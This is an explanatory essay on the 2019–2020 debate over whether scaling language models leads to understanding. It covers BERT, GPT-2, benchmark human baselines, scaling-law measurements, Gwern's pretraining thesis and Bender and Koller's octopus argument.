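# Academic skepticism about scaling language models in 2019 and 2020

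## Language models and the terms of the dispute in 2019

In 2019 and 2020, many linguists and researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the study of how computers handle human language) believed that enlarging language models would not make them understand language. A language model learns to predict the next or a missing piece of text from the text around it. Scaling means enlarging the model, its training data and the computation used to train it, while keeping the method largely the same. The strong form of the opposing view, the scaling hypothesis, is that scaling a suitable simple architecture is enough to produce ever more general intelligence. The dispute grew between October 2018, when Google published a model called BERT, and May 2020, when the AI company OpenAI published GPT-3, which had about 500 times as many parameters as BERT.

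### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She poured the coffee into the cup." From the words before "cup", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.40 to "cup", 0.25 to "mug" and nearly zero to "Tuesday". The training loss for this prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token, "cup", which is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. If the model had assigned "cup" a probability of 0.80, the loss would have been about 0.22. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, to lower the loss. The text itself supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label the data.

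Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, write the probability of a whole text x, made up of tokens s₁ to sₙ, as a product of such predictions:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the average loss per token measures how well the model predicts the text as a whole. Researchers often report the exponential of that average, called the perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

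Pretraining means running this procedure over a large general collection of text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained parameters further on labelled examples of one task, such as café reviews that people have marked as favorable or unfavorable.

### BERT and GPT-2

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google trained a model to fill in blanks. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of these, and had the model recover the originals from the words on both sides. In the coffee sentence, BERT might have to recover "poured" from context that includes "cup". The training text was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. For each task, they then added a single output layer and fine-tuned all the parameters, which took at most an hour on one of Google's specialized processors. The short fine-tuning time mattered a good deal for adoption, because a university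 group could not easily have pretrained BERT but could fine-tune it.

GPT-2 predicted text only from left to right, as in the coffee example. According to OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, it had ten times the parameters of the company's first GPT and was trained on more than ten times the data, 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and voted up. The larger difference from BERT was that GPT-2's makers skipped fine-tuning and wrote the task into the input. To get a summary, Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" after a news article and let the model continue. To get a translation, they supplied a few English sentences with their French equivalents, then a new English sentence and an equals sign.

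GPT-2's results varied widely across tasks. On a test of reading comprehension through dialogue, it scored 55 points, compared with 89 for humans, and matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. Its summaries barely outscored three sentences picked at random from the article, and Radford and colleagues called its performance without task training "still far from use-able" in practice. Its prose caught attention because it could stay coherent for a page. OpenAI reported that the model produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics, but also made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

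Models grew quickly after that.

| Model | Date | Developer | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | October 2018 | Google | 340 million |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | August 2019 | Nvidia | 8.3 billion |
| T5-11B | October 2019 | Google | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | February 2020 | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion |

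The parameter counts for BERT-large, GPT-2 and T5 come from their developers' papers. Those for Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG are the commonly quoted figures, and the count for GPT-3 comes from *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024). The rows are only roughly comparable because T5 has two halves, one that processes the input and one that writes the output. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) points out that such a design has twice the parameters of a one-part model but needs a similar amount of computation.

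### GLUE, SuperGLUE and the human baseline

Researchers compared these systems on benchmarks, fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. The most prominent in 2018 was GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which averages scores on nine tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two questions ask the same thing and whether one sentence follows from another. BERT-large scored 80.5 on it, against 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT. GPT-2 played little part in this competition. OpenAI left fine-tuning it on GLUE for later and was unsure whether its greater size would make up for the handicap of using only the words to the left. The gains came from BERT and its descendants, the best of which had reached 88.4 by early July 2019, above the human estimate of 87.1.

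*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) had already introduced a replacement benchmark, made up of eight tasks that were hard for current systems but not for college-educated English speakers. In one item, the system must choose whether the speaker's body cast a shadow over the grass because the sun was rising or because somebody had cut the grass. BERT averaged 69.0 and humans 89.8, and the team expected the gaps to be difficult to close. In October T5 scored 88.9. Much of its performance came from size, since the version with 220 million parameters scored 76.2 and the version with 11 billion was the best on every task. The revised training recipe also helped. When Raffel and colleagues trained an older design with 220 million parameters on as much text, the T5 of that size still beat it on every benchmark. *DeBERTa* (Pengcheng He and colleagues, 2020) presented the first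 single model to pass the human average, which scored 89.9 in December 2020 with a changed architecture and only 1.5 billion parameters.

Passing the "human baseline" on GLUE meant outscoring briefly trained crowdworkers, which did not establish that a model understood language. To set the baseline, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave crowdworkers short instructions and 20 practice items per task, then took the majority vote of five people on up to 500 test items. BERT beat these workers by more than 12 points on one measure of spotting duplicate questions, but it had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, and Nangia and Bowman could not work out concise instructions that matched the labels. On items where all five workers agreed, which presumably excludes many of the unclear ones, the human lead over BERT across GLUE widened from 6.6 points to 10.2. When BERT had only 500 training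 examples per task, its average fell to 68.5. Nangia and Bowman called their human baseline a conservative estimate, and doctoral students in linguistics had done better than the crowdworkers on the grammar task.

SuperGLUE had similar problems. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that on almost every task, humans had answered only a small sample of the test, while the machines answered all of it. For one set of yes/no questions, the sample was 3%. Pay on another task averaged $3.60 an hour. Some answer keys were also wrong. One passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key marks as true the statement that washing one's hair with it is bad. A person who reads the passage correctly is marked wrong, while a system may be marked right because it picked up statistical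 quirks that the training and test items share.

The average also obscures differences between tasks. Humans scored 100% on the cause-and-effect items and on the Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to in sentences where grammar alone does not settle it. The single DeBERTa model scored 96.8 and 95.9 on these tasks and offset the gap mostly with higher scores on two reading-comprehension tasks. T5 had beaten humans by a wide margin on the same two, and Raffel and colleagues suspected that the scoring rules favored machine-made answers. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) rescales each task so that human performance equals 1 and takes a geometric mean. By this measure, even the stronger DeBERTa ensemble scores 0.987, just below humans. DeBERTa's developers, He and colleagues, denied that their system was anywhere near human-level understanding, because people can handle a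 new task with few or no examples.

Flawed baselines make scores weaker evidence both for and against understanding, so none of this shows that the models understood nothing. Evidence of weakness also went out of date quickly. In May 2019, no system on the GLUE leaderboard had beaten the strategy of always giving the most frequent answer on its version of the Winograd schemas, and Nangia and Bowman described tasks of that kind as a serious blind spot of neural networks. By October, T5 scored 94.5 on the same task, against 95.9 for humans.

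### Three claims

Much of the argument about scale ran together three claims that need different evidence.

The loss claim is that larger models will keep predicting text better, at a predictable rate. The first half of this claim was hardly controversial. Devlin and colleagues wrote that researchers had long known it, and in their own experiments, increasing BERT from 3 layers to 24 and widening the layers cut its perplexity on unseen text from 5.84 to 3.23.

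The competence claim is that better prediction will bring broad, useful ability across language tasks. Devlin and colleagues presented a finding of this kind as new: very large models also did better on tasks with only a few thousand labelled examples. Radford and colleagues went further and offered a reason. Web pages contain translations, questions with answers, and summaries in passing, so a model with enough capacity should begin to learn these tasks because doing so helps it predict such pages. They called this speculation and tested it with GPT-2. Whether lower loss brings competence is an empirical question in any case, because the loss is an average over all tokens and the tokens that matter most to a reader may be few. For example, GPT-2's summaries sometimes got the number of cars in a crash wrong, an error that spoils a summary but barely changes the average.

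The understanding claim is that a system trained this way will, or could, understand language. The underwater fires show how it differs from the loss claim. Someone who accepts the loss claim expects a larger model to give "fire" a lower probability in passages about the sea bed, so that such fires become rare. That person can still maintain that the model has only learned which words tend to occur together, and does not know that water puts out fire or what either of them is. Someone who accepts the understanding claim would answer that a model which gets enough of the consequences right (the steam, the smoke, the sailors' relief) knows what there is to know about fire and water. Both people predict a lower loss, so a lower loss cannot settle their disagreement.

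Some researchers held mixed positions. Wang and colleagues accepted that pretraining yields "ever-better statistical summaries of text" but found many details of meaning hard to extract from the models without the right kind of labelled data. Their evidence came from a diagnostic set of sentence pairs that experts had tagged by linguistic phenomenon. The best systems scored 0.42 on this set, compared with 0.80 for humans, and did worse than chance on some phenomena, even though the main GLUE score had passed the human score.

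The best-known critics differed over which claims they denied:

- Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both computational linguists, denied the understanding claim for any system that learns from text alone, in a paper now best known for its thought experiment about an octopus.
- Tal Linzen and other linguists who ran controlled experiments mainly questioned the competence claim, since they doubted that high scores would carry over to sentences unlike those in the training data.
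- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, denied the understanding claim and a good part of the competence claim, on the ground that predicting text gives a system no reliable model of the world.
- Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, denied the understanding claim and the strong scaling hypothesis while granting that language models were useful.

None of them rested the case on denying the loss claim.

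### Academic NLP and the companies

In practice, "academic NLP" means the people who write and review papers for the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the meetings of its regional chapters, and a few sister conferences. Much of the early work on scale came from elsewhere. OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper on its own website, the T5 paper appeared in a machine-learning journal, and every model in the table above came from a company.

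University and company research still overlapped. The Google team presented BERT at the 2019 meeting of the ACL's North American chapter. The SuperGLUE group included researchers from New York University, the University of Washington, Facebook and DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory in London. Academics also built large models. OpenAI's six-month follow-up on GPT-2 (2019) lists GROVER, a model in the style of GPT-2 from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Its developers withheld the large versions and used the model to study how to detect machine-written text.

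## The case for scale before GPT-3

Since the early 2000s, NLP researchers had found that simple methods with a lot of text often beat cleverer methods with less. By January 2020, people who wanted larger language models also had measurements showing how loss fell as models grew, and some argued that a low enough loss would require understanding.

### More data against cleverer methods

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft tested how well systems could fill a gap in a sentence by choosing between words that writers mix up, such as "principal" and "principle" or "then" and "than". Any edited text supplies the answers, so training data costs almost nothing. Researchers had usually trained such systems on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill trained several standard learning methods on up to a billion words, and accuracy was still rising at the largest size. They suggested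 that the field reconsider how it divided its spending between refining algorithms and collecting text. Hestness, Narang and colleagues noted in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) that the errors in this experiment appear to follow a power law, so each doubling of the text cuts the error by the same percentage.

Machine translation provided a larger demonstration. An n-gram model counts how often short sequences of words occur. A five-gram model estimates the chance of "cup" after "the coffee into the" from the number of times each possible fifth word followed those four. Translation systems used such models to pick the candidate translation that read most like the target language. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google built n-gram models from up to 2 trillion tokens. The best methods for handling sequences that never occur in the training text took a lot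 of computation at that size, so Brants's group used a crude rule they called Stupid Backoff, which drops the first word, looks up the shorter sequence, and multiplies its frequency by 0.4. It did worse than the best method on small collections of text but nearly matched it on large ones.

In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) date the start of the first era of large language models to 2005. They draw a more cautious lesson from that era than the advocates of scale did, arguing that one group's advantage in scale is temporary, that data is still a bottleneck for many applications, and that there is still room for speculative approaches.

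The n-gram models also had a limit that more text could not realistically fix. A model with a five-word window cannot tell that a quotation mark opened twenty words earlier still needs closing, and no collection repeats enough twenty-word sequences to make a window of that length work. Translation eventually moved to neural networks, which did worse than the older systems on small collections and better on large ones. This history therefore supports simple methods that can make use of more data, but it does not show that any method will work if it is large enough.

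### Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin, because the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, published the short essay on 13 March 2019, a month after GPT-2 appeared. He argued that a researcher with a three-year project and a fixed computer may get the best results by building in human knowledge, such as an expert's sense of which chess positions are strong. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and a program that relies on search or learning overtakes the hand-built one. Sutton found this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

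Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" supports larger language models only if predicting text is one of the general methods that keep improving with computation, and Sutton did not try to show that it was.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied to Sutton six days later. In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks (2019) argued that the successful systems still depended on human ingenuity, which now went into designing the networks. Image-recognition networks, for example, are designed to treat a cat in the left corner of a picture as the same kind of thing as a cat in the right corner. Brooks also objected that such networks need far more examples than a child does, and that the growth in computing power Sutton relied on was slowing.

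Sutton had allowed for built-in assumptions as general as the one about the cat, so the two men disagreed mainly about how much designers would have to build in. Researchers could measure this for language models, at least in part, by holding a model's size fixed and changing its design.

### How loss falls with size

The GPT-2 paper already gave some indication that larger models would do better. Radford and colleagues trained four versions, from 117 million parameters to 1.5 billion, and tested each on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, without training on it. Perplexity fell with each increase in size, from 65.9 to 47.3, 40.3 and 35.8. The largest version still underfit its training text, and its predictions on unseen text kept improving with longer training.

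Hestness and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, had measured such trends more systematically in 2017. They covered machine translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. In each domain they drew random samples from a training set, each about twice the size of the last, so that the largest was 100 to 1,000 times the smallest. For each sample they searched for the model that made the fewest errors on separate test data. The whole project used about 50 years of processor time. In every domain, the error followed the same form:

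error ≈ a × m^(−β)

Here m is the amount of training data, a is a constant that depends on the task, and β determines how fast the error falls. Theoretical work mostly predicted a β of 0.5 or 1, but the measured values lay between 0.07 and 0.35. For translation, β was about 0.128, so halving the error would take about 225 times as much data, compared with four times as much if β were 0.5.

Better architectures lowered the curve without changing β. This supported the case for scale, because a better design gave a one-time gain while more data kept reducing the error at the same rate. But when β is small, matching that one-time gain takes much more data. At the translation rate, a design that cuts the error by 10% has the same effect as using 2.3 times the data.

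Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied language models alone and over a much wider range. The group, from OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, mainly trained Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-2, in which the processing of each token can draw directly on other tokens in the context. Their models ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary and word positions. Their training sets ran from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, taken from an enlarged version of GPT-2's web text. They also varied the shape of the network, the length of the context and the amount of computation. When data and training time were ample, the loss followed this formula:

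L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters and L is the average loss per token in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. Similar formulas held for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computation, with an exponent of 0.050.

Going from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion multiplies N by about 117. Since 117^(−0.076) is about 0.70, the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 30%, from 2.30 nats to 1.60, and that perplexity will fall from about 10 to about 5. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only 5%, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The prediction for GPT-3 also extrapolates to a model more than 100 times larger than any that Kaplan and colleagues had trained.

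Their experiments also bear on the disagreement between Sutton and Brooks. A Transformer's shape hardly mattered if its size stayed the same. One network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary. They predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers of the same size, but fell behind on later tokens, where more of the useful context lay further back. So the broad human choice of architecture still mattered a good deal, even though finer design choices did not.

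Kaplan and colleagues trained models on one collection of web text and tested them on books, Wikipedia and other web text. The loss was somewhat higher on these other sources, but as the models grew, it fell in parallel with the loss on text from the original collection. This is good evidence that larger models were not merely fitting the quirks of one collection more closely, and that the improvement in prediction was general, at least across ordinary written English.

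Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain the curves, but they knew the curves had to level off. Their formula implies that the loss can approach zero, which is impossible because text is partly unpredictable. Two of their formulas also conflicted at very large scale, where the loss predicted from computation fell below the lowest loss that the slowly growing training set would allow. They expected the laws to break down by that point, which they put at roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though they considered both numbers uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a constant for the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a theorem. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that the fitted numbers can also change with the architecture and the range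 of sizes.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the computation to train a model about five times larger on only twice the data. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found instead that model size and data should grow about equally. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the difference to the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues left out of their count.

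The loss claim mostly held up in later models. DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter *Gopher* was an exception. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that Gopher's loss departed noticeably from a line fitted to models of up to 7.1 billion parameters, either because Gopher was trained on too little data or because the trend itself was changing. The Chinchilla result favors the first explanation. For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a curve that levels off at a minimum loss, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy.

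### Why better prediction might require understanding

Someone can accept these curves without accepting that predicting text well enough amounts to understanding it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, connected prediction to understanding in a lecture in March 2019. *The Next Word* (Seabrook, 2019), published in *The New Yorker* that October, reported his claim that if a machine like GPT-2 had enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly, that would be "the equivalent of understanding".

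When Seabrook asked him about it, Sutskever said that he had used the word informally and that nobody really knows what it means for a system to understand something. He then revised the claim, saying that a system that predicts the next word well enough ought to understand, and one that predicts less well will understand incompletely. The second version is more useful, because even a perfect reader cannot know which word a writer will choose, but it doesn't specify how good the prediction has to be. Gary Marcus answered that predicting words is different from understanding them. David Ferrucci, who had led the development of IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, told Seabrook that he expected machines to reach understanding by combining learning with built-in knowledge.

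Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, explained the reasoning in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He wrote the essay after GPT-3 appeared, but its "pretraining thesis" does not depend on GPT-3's results. It starts from the observation that people's writing implicitly relies on logic, causes and facts about the physical world. A model that keeps getting better at predicting this writing will learn the easy regularities first, leaving only the hard ones. Gwern gives rough figures for these stages in bits per character, a measure of loss that uses base-2 logarithms.

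| Loss in bits per character | What the model's predictions reflect |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | Nothing, since every possible character gets the same probability |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling, punctuation, plurals and possessives |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Enough word order that sentences begin to make sense |
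| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns and imitation of genres, with text that sounds human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Gwern's figure for human performance |

The first steps reduce the loss by whole bits, but the later ones reduce it by very little. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" loses one bit, which over the sentence's 73 characters changes the average by only 0.014 bits, although any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Rarer mistakes affect the average even less. If a story describes a character as alive and, ten sentences later, as dead, Gwern estimates that the contradiction adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

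Gwern concludes that the last fraction of a bit of prediction error is the most valuable to remove. To remove it, a model has to predict that ice cream in a freezer will freeze rather than melt, keep track of who is alive, and follow the motives of a dozen people scheming over dinner. He asks on what grounds anyone could deny that a model understands if it could predict every text as well as a person can.

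Gwern also suggests how training could get that far. At first, a network can reduce its loss more easily by memorizing examples of addition than by learning a procedure for adding. But the web contains far more sums than a network can store, so eventually the simplest way to predict them all is to learn the procedure. He expects other kinds of reasoning to develop similarly if the model is large enough and the data is varied enough.

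Gwern himself had long found the thesis unconvincing, even though he calls it "logically impeccable". It reminded him of a magic trick, and of theoretical algorithms that would solve every problem on a computer larger than the universe. He gives several ways in which it could have failed in practice:

- The subtle evidence about causes and logic might be so rare that a model would need more text than exists.
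- Models of any feasible size might absorb only surface patterns.
- The architecture might be incapable of abstraction and level off at poor performance, however long it trained.
- Training might go on improving the loss by storing more facts, without any reasoning developing.

GPT-3 persuaded him that these obstacles had not been decisive.

The argument also has an internal weakness, because if reasoning makes so little difference to the average loss, a model can get very close to the best possible loss without it. The thesis shows that ideal prediction would require understanding, but a model only 0.01 bits short of ideal could still lack most of the reasoning involved. Gwern's account of addition gives a reason to expect models to find general procedures as they improve, but only experiments on particular abilities can show whether they do.

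The human figure is also an unreliable target. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess a text one character at a time and estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, which puts Gwern's 0.7 near the bottom of the range. A model's score also depends heavily on the text. *Scaling Language Models* lists GPT-3 at 0.62 bits per byte (nearly the same as bits per character in English) on a collection of web pages similar to part of its training data, but at 1.37, nearly twice Gwern's figure, on mathematics problems.

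### What the curves left out

The curves predicted a model's loss but not its specific abilities. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that it would be important to investigate whether lower loss led to better performance on language tasks. They thought smooth improvement in loss might hide large qualitative changes, just as steady economic growth does not show which technologies are behind it. This was a reason to expect surprises from larger models, but it gave no way to predict what they would be.

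The GPT-2 paper had some evidence that abilities would improve as the loss fell. Radford and colleagues reported that performance improved with the logarithm of model size across several tasks. Individual scores were less regular than the loss. In one test, the model chooses a missing noun in a children's story from ten candidates. The four versions of GPT-2, from smallest to largest, scored 87.7%, 92.4%, 93.5% and 93.3%. The largest did slightly worse than the model half its size, perhaps because there was little room left to improve. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, later addressed the worry that a lower loss might reflect only spurious details of the training text, and reported consistent gains across a broad range of tasks.

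Gwern states that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but this appears to mix two units. The 3.3 is in bits, because he took the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, while the 1.73 comes from a formula in the GPT-3 paper that gives nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss is ln 10, or about 2.30, so the reduction is about 25%. This figure is approximate because the two losses come from different test texts. On the same text, the Penn Treebank, perplexity fell from 35.8 for GPT-2 to 20.5 for GPT-3, a reduction of about 16% in the loss per word.

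Gwern calculated that a successor with 1,000 times GPT-3's computation would bring the loss down to 1.24 nats if the trend continued, a further reduction of 28%. With the units corrected, that step would be about as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, instead of much smaller. He did not know which abilities such a model would gain, and he knew of nobody who had quantitatively predicted the model size at which GPT-3's abilities would appear.

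## The argument that form alone cannot teach meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on form, the observable signal of language, "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They were disputing the assumption behind the case for scale, that text contains enough evidence about the world for a good predictor to learn what the words mean.

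The paper came out of a long quarrel on Twitter, and its acknowledgments trace it to a 2018 "mega-thread". In an oral history that Quanta Magazine published in April 2025, Bender recalled arguing repeatedly with people who insisted that language models really do understand. One dispute was about using BERT to fill in the blacked-out passages of the Mueller report, the American special counsel's report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Koller suggested settling the matter by writing a peer-reviewed version of the argument, but Bender said that the paper did not settle it. Bender and Koller won the award for best theme paper at the July 2020 ACL meeting, whose theme was where the field had been and where it was going.

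Bender and Koller objected partly to the words researchers used. Devlin and colleagues, for instance, had described one of BERT's training tasks as a way to train a model that "understands sentence relationships". Bender and Koller wrote that if researchers meant such words in the human sense, they were grossly overclaiming, and the press repeated the claims.

### Form, conventional meaning and intent

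Bender and Koller count as form any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file, or movements of the mouth or hands. People produce forms for a purpose. They want to pass on information, get somebody to do something, or simply be sociable. Bender and Koller call this purpose the communicative intent, and define meaning as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M is the set of pairs (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding means recovering i from e. The intent must concern something outside language, but this can be something non-physical, such as a bank account, a computer file system or an imaginary world.

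The conventional meaning of an expression is the part that stays constant across all the contexts in which people use it. Each language has a relation C ⊆ E × S, which pairs expressions with their conventional meanings. The conventional meaning of "It's cold in here" concerns the temperature of a place, but the person who says it may want the window shut. A listener who knows English understands the conventional meaning, then uses it and knowledge of the room to guess what the speaker wants. Bender and Koller require only that conventional meanings have an interpretation, such as a way to test a sentence for truth against a model of the world, and they leave open what conventional meanings are.

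Under these definitions, meaning relates expressions to something outside language, and a language model's training data contains only the expressions. The argument is that a learner that sees only one side of this relation has too little evidence to learn how the two sides connect, so it cannot learn meaning.

The argument concerns the kind of data a model is trained on, so adding more data of the same kind does not affect it. If it is sound, GPT-3 was no closer to understanding than BERT, and a model a million times larger would be no closer either. Bender and Koller could therefore accept every loss curve that Kaplan and colleagues had published in January 2020 and still deny that scaling produces any understanding.

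### The octopus

Bender and Koller's best-known illustration begins with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and he eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

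O may well manage small talk without being detected, because such messages mostly serve a social function and only have to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it, and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, but he has noticed that these words appear in contexts like those of "nails" and "mangos". He therefore sends what B used to say on such occasions, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept the reply, but Bender and Koller maintain that she alone gives it meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. This request would expose O, but A does not live long enough to notice.

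In December 2019 Bender and Koller tried the bear scene on GPT-2. The output after A's plea was "You're not going to get away with this!" When they rewrote the prompt so that a survival expert was about to give advice, one continuation included advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". Four of the five completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other contained no number. They concluded that GPT-2 could not do the sum, and argued that no pure language model could.

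With this story, Bender and Koller added a prediction about behavior to their argument about learning. They wrote that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test" because it cannot connect its words to the world. The prediction is hard to check, since a model can pass any number of tests and still fail the next. The exception was arithmetic, where they named a specific task, and GPT-3 got their sums right that summer.

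Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, wrote the most thorough early reply, *To Dissect an Octopus*, in July 2020. He pointed out that the catapult and the bear were illustrations, and that people who argued over whether a particular reply would fool A had missed their purpose. Bender had likewise said in the conference chat that the story was meant to show what was missing from O's input. But in the same chat Koller agreed with a summary in which some test would always tell the two kinds of system apart, and added that unrestricted communication would eventually expose the learner that had only seen form. So their position did include a prediction about behavior, even if the particular scenes were not meant as tests.

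Michael also thought the GPT-2 experiments unfair. O was tested on producing B's replies, which it had trained on, whereas GPT-2 trained on web pages and then had to give sound advice. A web page on which a man cries out that a bear is chasing him is probably a story, so a silly continuation may be a good prediction. People are also more likely to write "pigs fly" than "pigs walk", so a model that predicts text well will sometimes assign a higher probability to the false statement. A bad answer may mean that the model lacks some ability, or that the prompt did not elicit it.

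Michael also warned skeptics not to dismiss every test that a model passes. At a 2015 symposium, someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose the Winograd schemas as a test of common sense, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She answered that the schemas would then not be the test their designers had thought. Michael thought she was right about the schemas, but that anyone who always answers this way has ruled out all possible evidence. Bender and Koller came close to doing this when they discussed translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences. They wrote that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but then suggested it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding.

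The octopus story also shows how close Bender and Koller are to Gwern Branwen's pretraining thesis. Both sides hold that nobody could keep predicting B's replies, including those about catapults and bears, without understanding them. Gwern infers that a model that keeps getting better at prediction must come to understand, while Bender and Koller infer that a model trained only on text will stop short of predicting that well. They argue that people constantly form new intents, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorize infinitely many replies. This rules out memorizing, but an octopus might also find general rules that cover new cases, as Gwern expects of a network trained on more sums than it can store. The two sides differ on whether text contains enough evidence to find such rules.

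### The Java test and how children learn

To help A with the bear, the octopus needs ingenuity as well as an understanding of meaning. Bender and Koller offered a simpler case to separate the two. They define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. A language model of any type is trained, for any length of time, on all the well-formed Java code published on GitHub, but without a compiler or sample inputs and outputs. It must then give the result of running a program. A second case uses English text and a pile of unlabeled photographs, with nothing to connect the two. After training, the model must answer questions about a photograph, such as "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?"

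Bender and Koller readily grant that both tests are ridiculous and that a person would fail them too. They are interested in the reason for the failure, which is that the training data leaves out what the code does and what the sentences are about.

Bender and Koller also drew on research into how children learn language. In one experiment, infants from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. In another, toddlers learned a new word from a person who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from somebody speaking behind a screen. These findings counter the claim that children learn a language just by listening to it, but they are weaker evidence about machines. An infant who hears a few hours of Mandarin is a very different learner from the octopus in Bender and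 Koller's thought experiment, which studies messages on a cable indefinitely, and their argument was supposed to hold for any learner.

### What Bender and Koller conceded

The argument applies only to systems trained solely to predict strings. Bender and Koller accepted that a model could learn meaning from text combined with photographs, records of eye gaze, or dialogues marked for success, to the extent that such data represents what people intend. They also accepted that labeled data goes beyond form. For example, labels marking one sentence as following from another contain some information about meaning, and a sophisticated enough network might learn from it. They allowed that even the "TL;DR:" cue Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 might count as a signal beyond pure form.

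Because of these concessions, the argument does not cover many later AI systems. OpenAI trained ChatGPT further on example answers written by people and on their ratings of its replies, and developers have since trained many models on images or on the results of running code. Anyone who extends the conclusion to these systems has to argue that the added data is too little to teach meaning, which is an empirical claim about quantity.

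Bender and Koller wrote that BERT had probably learned a "potentially useful, but incomplete, reflection" of meaning, and that large models might well become components of a system that did understand. They advised the field to ask whether its progress was leading toward the right goal, because earlier generations of researchers had also made steady progress, with grammars and then with statistics, until they ran into problems their methods could not solve.

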